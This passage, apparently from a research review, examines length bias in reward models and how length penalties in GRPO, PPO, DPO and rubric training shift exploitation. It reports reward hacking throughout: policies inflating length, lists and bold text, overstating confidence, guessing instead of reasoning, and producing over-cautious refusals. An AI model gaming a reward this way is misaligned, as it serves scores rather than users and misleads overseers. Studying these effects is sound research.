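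A separate check supports this split between biases. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise each bias from the activations, removed the one direction it relied on, and trained it again. Guessing would score 0.5. For length, the classifier's score fell from 0.996 to 0.509 in the AllenAI model, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 in the smallest Skywork model, which probably stores information about length in several places. The classifier had trouble telling helpful from harmful agreement even before the direction was removed.

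### RM-Bench and what its gaps mean

*One Bias After Another* did not test lists or bold text. RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark that covers formatting. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) describe it in detail in *Patterning in Practice*. It uses pairs of better and worse answers on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each answer exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one gives nine combinations, which the benchmark sorts into three groups.

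- In the Easy group, the better answer has the more elaborate style, so a bias towards style helps.
- In the Normal group, both answers have the same style.
- In the Hard group, the worse answer has the more elaborate style, so the same bias hurts.

A reward model that responds only to content should score about the same on all three. A large drop from Easy to Hard means that style determines many of the comparisons, and a higher score on Hard than on Easy means that the reward model now penalizes elaborate answers.

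The gap doesn't show which feature is responsible. Of the three style pairings in the Hard group, one differs only in length, one only in Markdown, and one in both. A reward model that no longer rewards length but still rewards bold text would still have a gap, and its group averages could match those of a model with a milder bias toward both. Separate scores for all nine style combinations would distinguish the two models.

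*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses RM-Bench to compare three corrections on two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion). Two of the corrections deal only with length. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other, by Huang and colleagues (2025), uses a regression to estimate how much of the reward comes from length, and subtracts that part.

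The third correction is their own and covers five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They scored a sample of 500 comparisons and looked for neurons whose activity tracked each feature. They then fixed those neurons, fewer than 2% of the network's total, at their median values, so their activity no longer varies between answers.

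| Reward model and correction | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| GRM, five-feature correction | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
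| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |
| FsfairX, five-feature correction | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 39.9 |

The regression nearly closed the gap for GRM and reversed it for FsfairX. Afterwards, FsfairX picked the better answer 80% of the time when that answer was the plainer one and 60% when it was the more elaborate one. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 71.33% to 71.28%, so the reversal doesn't show in the overall score.

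Shinoda and colleagues present their method as avoiding the trade-off in which length corrections lose on Easy what they gain on Hard, and it does avoid the losses. But a reward model that has stopped relying on style should lose some accuracy on Easy, where part of its accuracy came from style. The gap between Easy and Hard is about as wide after their correction as before, so the method left most of the bias in place on this benchmark.

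### Whether correcting length changed the other features

The same paper has some evidence on this from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The researchers split the benchmark according to whether the better answer had more or less of each feature than the worse one. The two length-only corrections don't target the other four features, so changes in the subsets for those features could reveal substitution.

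The length regression mostly seemed to reduce FsfairX's reliance on other features. Its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 87.0% on pairs whose better answer had fewer paragraphs, and from 71.1% to 78.4% on pairs whose better answer had fewer exclamation marks. GRM's results were mixed, and its accuracy on the paragraph subset fell by about three points under the same regression.

This is weak evidence, because an answer with fewer paragraphs is usually also shorter. The length and paragraph subsets probably share many pairs, and a length correction would raise accuracy on those pairs even if the weight on paragraph breaks stayed the same. The bold-text evidence is even weaker, because every score for pairs whose better answer had less bold text is exactly 66.67% or 100%, which suggests that the subset contains only a few pairs. The paper did not test confident tone or agreement with the user. It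 also trained policies on comparisons labelled by the corrected reward models, but it reports their win rates, benchmark scores and length without giving counts of the other features.

Wang and colleagues worked on the training data instead. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on a Skywork preference dataset, then estimated how giving more weight to each training comparison would change the model's error on each RM-Bench group. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained network and checked whether the versions that did better on a given comparison also did better on a group such as Hard. They then calculated a weight for every comparison that would make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it with those weights.

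Accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, which cut the gap from 45 points to 17. Because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test, the independent check on RewardBench 2 matters more, and accuracy there fell only from 77.4% to 76.0%. For comparison, the paper cites results for SteerRM (Sun and colleagues, 2026), which removes style features from inside the network. With a different reward model, SteerRM gained 10.3 points on Hard and lost 5.5 on Easy.

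The reweighting also made accuracy collapse on safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse. The worse answers in that category are presumably refusals, in which case correcting for length and formatting made the reward model more favourable to refusing. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to a small class of training comparisons and confirmed it with a further experiment. They then set separate targets for each domain and difficulty group, fifteen in all. This version gained 10.2 points on Hard and 1.7 overall, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. The researchers could see the effect on refusals because RM-Bench has a category for it, but the benchmark has no category for confident tone.

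### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

Developers often summarise length bias as a single correlation between reward and length, pooled over answers to many prompts. This can mislead. The AllenAI model's reward has a pooled correlation of 0.37 with length on RewardBench 2, yet the same model gives verbose solutions lower rewards on GSM8K.

The number combines two effects. Longer answers to the same prompt may score higher, and prompts that call for long answers may get higher scores for all their answers. Only the first effect matters for training, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged.

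Take an invented case with a quick question and a request for a detailed explanation, and three answers to each:

| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Quick question | 200 | 1.5 | −0.21 |
| Quick question | 300 | 1.0 | −1.57 |
| Detailed explanation | 500 | 5.0 | 0.71 |
| Detailed explanation | 600 | 5.5 | 0.36 |
| Detailed explanation | 700 | 5.0 | −1.00 |

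Within each prompt, length and score have zero correlation, and the middle-length answer scores highest because it is better. Over all six answers the correlation is 0.92, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. The best-fit line through the six points rises by 0.86 points per 100 tokens, and subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero. But this creates a bias against length within each prompt, where there was none before. The within-prompt correlation falls to −0.95, and the shortest answer scores highest for both prompts.

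The pooled correlation between length and score can also be negative, because harder mathematics questions tend to draw longer solutions that are more often wrong and score lower. Cancelling this correlation means rewarding length, which gives the longer of two solutions to the same question an unearned advantage.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this problem in real reward models, the five from *One Bias After Another*. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers fitted both Huang and colleagues' regression and the removal of a length direction on one set of AlpacaEval prompts, then tested them on 512 others.

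As intended, the regression cut the average absolute pooled correlation between reward and length across the five models from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Removing the length direction lowered the within-prompt correlation to 0.035.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After regression | After removing direction | Win rate after regression (%) | Win rate after removing direction (%) |
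|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The length-controlled win rates compare the answers picked by the corrected reward model with those picked by the uncorrected one, so 50% means no change. After the regression, all four newer models favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the old one.

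Selection amplifies the effect of even small correlations like these. The best of 64 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.35 standard deviations above the mean, so with a correlation of −0.228, the selected answer would be about half a standard deviation shorter than a typical one.

On 807 GSM8K questions, the regression's error went in the opposite direction. After the correction, all five reward models favoured longer solutions, and the four newer ones had a stronger length correlation than before. For the AllenAI model, the share of selected solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The pattern for harder questions described above would explain these results, but the papers don't test this.

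On average, removing the direction did better than the regression on both AlpacaEval and GSM8K, but not for every model. The regression brought Skywork-Llama-8B's within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero, and with it Skywork-Qwen-0.6B picked correct solutions slightly more often on GSM8K (66.2% against 65.7%). Most puzzlingly, removing the direction brought the AllenAI model's within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval almost to zero, yet the answers it then selected won only 46.2% of comparisons against its earlier choices. Either something other than length changed for the worse, or the shorter answers it used to favour were better. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure the lists, tone or agreement of the selected answers, so they can't say which happened, or whether it counts as overcorrection or harmful bias substitution in their own classification.

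### How far these tests predict a trained policy

A reward model's score on answer pairs only loosely predicts training results. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. They also cite Ivison and colleagues (2024), whose highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench produced the weakest of four policies, although the policies differed by only 1.2 points on average and each came from a single run. Shinoda and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter reward model had the best overall scores on both of their benchmarks, but policies trained on its choices often did worse than those trained on the choices of the small corrected models.

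Best-of-N selection comes closer to training, but it can't reach text that the starting policy almost never writes. If a policy uses an odd phrasing once in a thousand answers, that phrasing will appear in only about 6% of batches of 64, so the test will rarely show that the reward model overvalues it. The results are also specific to the 1-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers, and the impossibility theorem shows that the same corrected reward can help one starting policy and harm another.

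A bias that these tests measure well may not appear in training when expected. Lamparth and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B, which lost 27 points to hedging, as the reward model in their GRPO run. When they trained a policy on it with no length penalty, the policy's stated confidence stayed at its starting level. It rose only in the runs that penalised length. Stated confidence, a probability that the policy attaches to its answer, differs from an opening phrase of doubt, so the two measurements could differ for that reason alone. But all of those runs used the same reward model, so a hedging test on it would have given the same 27 points whether or not the developers planned to penalise length.

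## Training experiments with length penalties

Few groups have trained a policy both with and without length control and measured anything besides length. The GRPO run by Lamparth and colleagues comes closest to a full comparison and is also the main published example of bias substitution.

### A token penalty in GRPO

The group started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, using prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens, and Skywork-Llama-8B scored them. The researchers subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from each score before GRPO compared the answers. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, kept β at 0.02 and trained for 600 steps, with four random seeds per setting.

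The researchers measured answer length on 50 held-out prompts. They tested knowledge with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the policy had to give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, which is its stated confidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each guess matched the reference answer. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the policy's answers to 500 questions and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

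The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
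| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative.

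The heavier penalty shortened answers by 17%. Accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points, stated confidence rose by 4, and confidence predicted correctness less well. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy didn't change significantly. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on every knowledge and confidence measure, so the penalty, not ordinary training on this reward, caused these changes.

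### Substitution or lost ability

Lamparth and colleagues classify the λ = 8 result as harmful bias substitution. They treat TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and stated confidence as a spurious feature, so a fall in accuracy and a rise in confidence meet their definition. They attribute the rise in confidence to the loss of hedging, since both the penalty and the reward model discourage hedging. They use the steady MMLU score to rule out a general loss of ability.

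The numbers fit a loss of ability at least as well. The gap between average confidence and TriviaQA accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounted for about four fifths of the increase. A policy that got worse at trivia without lowering its confidence to match would produce much the same result. Without the 4-point rise in confidence, the result would count as overcorrection under the group's scheme.

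MMLU is also a weak control. Its questions ask for a single letter, so a policy can do well by recognising the right option even if it has become worse at producing answers. The group didn't measure whether penalised policies declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy. They consider this unlikely because no rescaling of the confidence scores would remove the drops in accuracy and AUROC. This rules out a mere shift in how the policy reports confidence, but not an increase in refusals.

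The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling 1,000 questions accounts for only about 3 points of error either way, so most of the width must come from differences between the four seeds. The penalty probably hurt accuracy badly in some runs and much less in others, so the average of 0.41 may not be typical of any run.

The size of the penalty matters too. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, from 192 to 204, whereas Singhal and colleagues saw lengths more than double on one of their datasets. The 256-token cap probably limited growth. At λ = 4, answers were already slightly shorter than the starting model's, and the accuracy interval overlaps the one for no penalty. The clear harm came at λ = 8, when the penalty pushed answers 22 tokens below their starting length. Lamparth and colleagues treat λ = 4 as an early stage of the same substitution,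 with too few seeds (four) to confirm it, but the penalty could equally have been about the right size at that setting.

The group also didn't score the quality of the shortened answers. They measured length on ordinary instructions and accuracy on trivia questions, so answers to everyday requests could have improved while trivia accuracy fell. They didn't count list items, bold text or caveats. A separate audit they cite tested 17 attributes on this reward model and found 10 that it rewarded but a strong judge model disfavoured, including fabricated quotations and invented supporting details. The policy could have moved towards any of these without the group detecting it.

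The researchers also didn't check whether the reward model rewarded stated confidence in the policy's own answers. They propose regressing the scores on confidence with length held fixed, and expect the result to support their interpretation. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that a length penalty can do serious harm that doesn't show up in token counts or multiple-choice scores. It is less certain that the policy was exploiting confidence. The evidence comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

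### Refusals under a penalised PPO policy

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of limiting reward hacking in PPO, including the token penalty of Singhal and colleagues. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and Miao and colleagues identified the remaining hacking as over-cautious refusals.

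The reward models in the dialogue experiments were trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which could teach them to favour caution with or without a length penalty. There is no refusal count from a matching run without the penalty, so the refusals may have already been present and become noticeable only once the padding was gone.

Miao and colleagues also give win rates that show how much the penalty helped. GPT-4 compared their own method, called EPPO, with each alternative. The table shows how often EPPO won when the policy was Llama3-8B, so a lower number means a stronger rival:

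| Rival policy | Helpfulness prompts (%) | Harmlessness prompts (%) | AlpacaFarm prompts (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 76 | 78 | 68 | 66 |
| PPO with a length penalty | 69 | 52 | 58 | 46 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59 | 46 | 51 | 57 |

The length penalty made PPO more competitive with EPPO on all four sets of prompts. The KL penalty helped more than the length penalty on the three dialogue sets and less on summaries. A KL penalty discourages drift in every feature, including unnamed ones, so this pattern is consistent with dialogue policies exploiting more than length. These comparisons are indirect, though. EPPO was the paper's own method, and the judge's bias toward longer answers could have affected the results.

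EPPO addresses unnamed features by penalising a change inside the network, the drop in the total size of the activations between the input and output of the last layer. This drop is called energy loss, and it increased more in answers that GPT-4 had flagged as hacking. The researchers also added EPPO to ODIN, a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model. On helpfulness prompts, the combination beat ODIN alone 67% to 8%, with the rest ties. The policy trained with ODIN therefore still had a lot of room to improve after length control, though the win rates don't show which feature was responsible.

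### Length terms in DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced R-DPO, the version of DPO with a length term in its loss. They add this term to the margin by which the model should prefer the chosen answer:

α × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer)

Suppose α is 0.01 and the model's implicit reward is the same for both answers in a pair. Ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term adds 1 to the margin and the weight falls to about 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to about 0.73. Training thus gives less weight to pairs where length could explain the preference and more to pairs where the shorter answer won.

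The group tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with two datasets. The answers human raters preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, at 79.6 against 75.7 tokens in dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries. But ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average. With the length term, answer lengths stayed much closer to those of the starting model. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

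Comparing runs at equal length is more informative. Runs with a weak KL penalty and a length term produced answers about as long as runs with a strong KL penalty and no length term. The length-controlled runs had higher win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. They had also drifted further from the starting model, so the policies had changed in ways other than length. GPT-4's preference for their answers suggests that much of the change was improvement, but it could also include lists or a tone that GPT-4 favors, which the researchers didn't measure.

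In Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. After that, only length and drift from the starting model increased. The run with a length penalty kept improving over two epochs. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns length, the easy feature, and then fails to learn harder ones. If so, length control can redirect training towards quality.

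The paper also gave early evidence that tests on fixed data can miss a reward's dependence on length. On the training comparisons, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and the correlation was negative with a strong length term. But on each policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward, even with the length term.

Part of this apparent length exploitation after the correction arises because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On the policy's own samples, the average amount each token adds is proportional to a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Longer samples therefore tend to accumulate more implicit reward even if the policy has no preference for length. The percentages don't distinguish this effect from real length bias.

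Later methods changed the DPO loss in other ways. SimPO and LMPO drop the starting model from the loss, while SamPO keeps it. SimPO also divides the implicit reward by the answer's length. Lamparth and colleagues count all three methods among the 30 surveyed works that lack the measurements to rule out bias substitution. Park and colleagues warned that their method, R-DPO, needs an explicit penalty function and may not prevent exploitation of features other than length.

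### Penalties that remove the reasoning

Models that reason before answering write much longer text, so developers have a strong incentive to shorten it. But the model may then stop working through the problem. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that length penalties applied throughout training can cause reward hacking in which the reasoning collapses.

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.05 points per 100 tokens. On a hard problem, the policy is right 30% of the time if it reasons for 1,000 tokens and 5% of the time if it guesses in 50. Reasoning earns 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 on average and guessing earns 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025, so the policy does better by guessing. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, reasoning earns more, at 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 compared with about 0.05 for guessing.

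*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a collapse of this kind in a recommendation model that reasons before it writes a search query. Under a fixed token penalty, the model went through a phase of predicting the query directly, with little visible reasoning. Continued pressure then removed the reasoning faster than the policy could learn to keep its queries grounded in the user's data. The report explains that the model can still get reward by guessing a popular query without using the input. That is a shift to another exploit, since popular queries can earn reward without personalisation. The report also warns against rewarding an exact target length, because a policy can fill the remaining tokens with repetition.

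How the penalty is spread over the answer also matters. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several designs on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. A penalty on total length cut reasoning by more than 56%. A fixed penalty on every step badly hurt results on AIME, a difficult math competition. Spreading a set total penalty evenly across the steps brought average accuracy back up to 53.4%. The paper's own method, SWAP, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676. Shortening the same model's reasoning can therefore lower accuracy under one penalty but not under another.

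Several newer methods make the reward for brevity depend on the answer being good. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites Short-RL, a 2025 method that trains more stably because it penalises length only in correct answers, though it was still unclear why this prevents collapse. Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that depends on how an answer's length compares with the average for its group, so a wrong answer with a reward of zero gains nothing from being short. Their sample solutions keep the logical steps and lose most of the repeated calculations and self-doubt, but a few samples can't establish how often this happens.

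*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) extends the idea to open-ended tasks, where a learned reward model, a rubric or a judge model supplies the score. It limits the bonus for shortening with a threshold, and only 0.7% to 1.3% of the answers that received a bonus reached that threshold.

Reasoning can also collapse without a length penalty. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the final label was right, and explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, with some losing all content. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar collapse after about 70 training steps, because the policy could earn the same reward or more by guessing the label. A drop in length under a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty caused it, and showing that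 it did requires a matching run without the penalty.

### Length under rubric rewards

Some developers replace the learned reward with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one, but this doesn't prevent verbosity exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found that answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, they grew from 2,067 to 3,444.

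Presence-based criteria give points when an answer includes something, such as a recommended test, and absence-based criteria give points when it avoids something. Across 500 prompts and eight stages of training, longer answers satisfied more presence-based criteria, while length had almost no relationship with absence-based ones. Lamparth and colleagues report that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the rubric weight. A policy can satisfy these criteria by mentioning everything they might cover.

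Longer answers also contain more factual claims, each of which could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found accuracy trends consistent with this, though they stress that their analysis is correlational. If this explanation is right, a correction that made the policy include fewer claims would reduce both length and false claims.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained policies on rubrics and separately measured a quality it calls appropriateness. A length-matched variant wrote answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness did not change. The paper concludes that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the policy from learning much.

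Changing how the rubric assigned points did help. The paper's method, ProRubric, groups criteria into structured protocols instead of adding up separate items. With an equal budget of 2,048 tokens, its answers won 83% of decided blind comparisons against the ordinary rubric policy in medicine and 79% in science. Length control alone had removed the extra text without making the answers more suitable, which is close to the "no useful difference" outcome.

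A length penalty can still be useful as one part of a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of training a model to reason about sound. Answers shrank almost to nothing with ordinary GRPO, grew without limit with the rubric-based method minus its length penalty, and stayed stable in length with the full method, which included the penalty. The penalty offset the rest of the reward's tendency to encourage longer answers. Stable length doesn't show that the model avoided other exploits.

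### Adding a penalty for each new exploit

If a policy finds a new exploit after each correction, developers can keep adding penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) did this during training and recorded the step at which each penalty began. Judging by the penalty names, its two tasks were probably counselling conversations and story writing.

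In the story task, the researchers penalised excessive length at step 25, length inflation with a repeated plot at step 30, and excessive length again at step 45. They then penalised overlong sentimental epilogues (step 50), dialogue that reads like a philosophical treatise (step 55) and stray document artefacts mid-story (step 175). In the conversation task, they penalised restating what the user had said before asking a question (step 30), conversational filler (step 47) and overly detailed lists of instructions (step 187).

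This pattern is consistent with a sequence of substitutions, and it includes features that a token count can't distinguish. But the dates record when the researchers introduced each penalty, and they don't show that the earlier penalty caused the later behaviour, which might have been present from the start or might have grown in any long run against that reward model. Several of the later exploits also make the text longer. A sentimental epilogue, for example, may have appeared because the length penalty was too weak, rather than because the policy had switched from length to another feature.

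The experiments differ in what they controlled and what they counted:

| Run | Control | Features measured | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues, GRPO | Subtracted token penalty | Length, stated confidence, sycophancy, two knowledge tests | Length and open-question accuracy fell, confidence rose |
| Miao and colleagues, PPO | Subtracted token penalty | GPT-4 win rates, examples of hacked answers | Win rate declined late in training, refusals appeared in examples |
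| Park and colleagues, DPO | Length term in the loss | Length, GPT-4 win rates, drift from the starting model | Length fell, win rates held, drift rose in matched-length comparisons |
| *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* | Fixed additive token penalty | Reasoning length, query quality | Reasoning disappeared and queries lost their grounding |
| *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Several penalty designs | Reasoning length, accuracy | Length fell, and accuracy depended on the design |
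| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Length-matched variant | Length, appropriateness | Length fell, appropriateness didn't change |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* | Length penalty within a rubric reward | Length | Length stayed stable instead of growing |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* | A series of named penalties | Share of answers showing each named behaviour | Researchers added penalties for other behaviours after those for length |
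| Mahmoud and colleagues | None | Length, rubric criteria met | Both rose |

Only the GRPO experiment measures an off-target feature in matching runs with and without the penalty, each repeated across several seeds. None of these experiments reports counts of list items or bold text with and without a length penalty, although formatting is the feature developers might most expect a model to exploit instead of length.

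### Features that fall along with length

When training shortens answers, other features can decline too, so exploitation doesn't necessarily move to them. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a question-answering policy on separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight shortened the answers and lowered the factuality and completeness rewards. Although this isn't a length penalty, it had a similar effect. The researchers could see the trade-off only because they scored the three qualities separately. The policy lost useful content, which fits overcorrection better than a move to a new exploit.

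Beigi and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that sycophancy and excess length rose and fell together, which shows that one exploit does not always replace another. This could happen if a policy learns a general tendency to produce whatever its reward model scores highly. Correcting that tendency would then reduce several exploits at once, whereas a token penalty might reduce only excess length.

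Lamparth and colleagues found that sycophancy was linked to shorter answers in the Reddit data, which leads to the opposite prediction. Their GRPO run supports neither prediction, because the share of correct answers that the policy abandoned when challenged showed no clear trend as the penalty grew. Giving in to a challenge is also a different behaviour from siding with someone in a dispute. The researchers suggest that training had little room to make the starting model more sycophantic because it already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, but it could still have abandoned the remaining third or so.

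## Measurements of the text: lists, padding, repetition, restated questions and caveats

Researchers can look for substitution by counting features in the answers a policy writes. A program can count list items and bold text, but identifying padding and needless caveats requires a judgement about what the reader already knows. Almost all published counts come from policies trained without length control, so they show which features grow in that setting but rarely how those features change under a length penalty.

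### Counts and rates

Suppose a policy writes 8 bullet points in a 400-token answer, or 2 per 100 tokens. After length control, it writes the same 8 bullets in 200 tokens, or 4 per 100. A researcher who reported only the doubled rate would find substitution, even though the number of bullets had not changed.

| Answer | Tokens | Bullets | Bullets per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before length control | 400 | 8 | 2 |
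| After, same bullets | 200 | 8 | 4 |
| After, slightly fewer bullets | 200 | 6 | 3 |
| After, bullets cut in proportion | 200 | 4 | 2 |

In the third row the count falls while the rate rises, so researchers need both measures, as well as a baseline. A good baseline is the set of answers of about 200 tokens that an unpenalised policy writes to the same prompts. If those answers average 5 bullets, a penalised policy that writes 8 is using 3 more than its shorter length explains. If they average 8, the penalised policy is writing the kind of short answer that the unpenalised policy already writes.

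Most studies report a third measure, the share of answers that contain at least one list. This doesn't distinguish a list of 3 items from a list of 30. It should also tend to fall as answers get shorter, because a short answer has less room for a list. If length halves and the share stays constant, the policy may be relying on lists more heavily.

For padding, the same arithmetic can mean that the policy has lost content, rather than taken up padding as a new exploit. Suppose a 400-token answer contains 120 tokens of padding, and after length control a 200-token answer contains 80. Padding has fallen by a third, but its share has risen from 30% to 40% because useful text has dropped from 280 tokens to 120.

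### Which formats raters and reward models favour

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tracked seven features: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are...". They first compared preferred and rejected answers in preference datasets. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose longer answers and those with more bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

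The preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately. Its preferred answers were 13% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 36% on AlpacaEval. But in all these datasets the two answers differ in content as well as format. A stronger model might write better answers and also use more lists, which would produce the same averages even if the judges didn't favor lists themselves.

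The paper's second test isolates the effect of format. The researchers removed a feature from answers that had it, then had each judge or reward model compare the two versions. They built 200 pairs for each feature and counted ties as half a win, so a model unaffected by the feature should choose the formatted version about 50% of the time. Sampling error could shift that by about 7 points either way. The two versions had nearly the same length, so length can't explain much of the result.

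| Judge or reward model | Bold (%) | List (%) | Emoji (%) | Exclamation (%) | Link (%) | Affirmative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

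GPT-4's result for lists is the least certain of its six, because it called 53% of those pairs a tie and the paper's detailed counts imply a figure of 71%. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of content separately, showed no preference for lists but chose the bold version almost every time, so a reward model can lack one formatting bias and have an extreme form of another.

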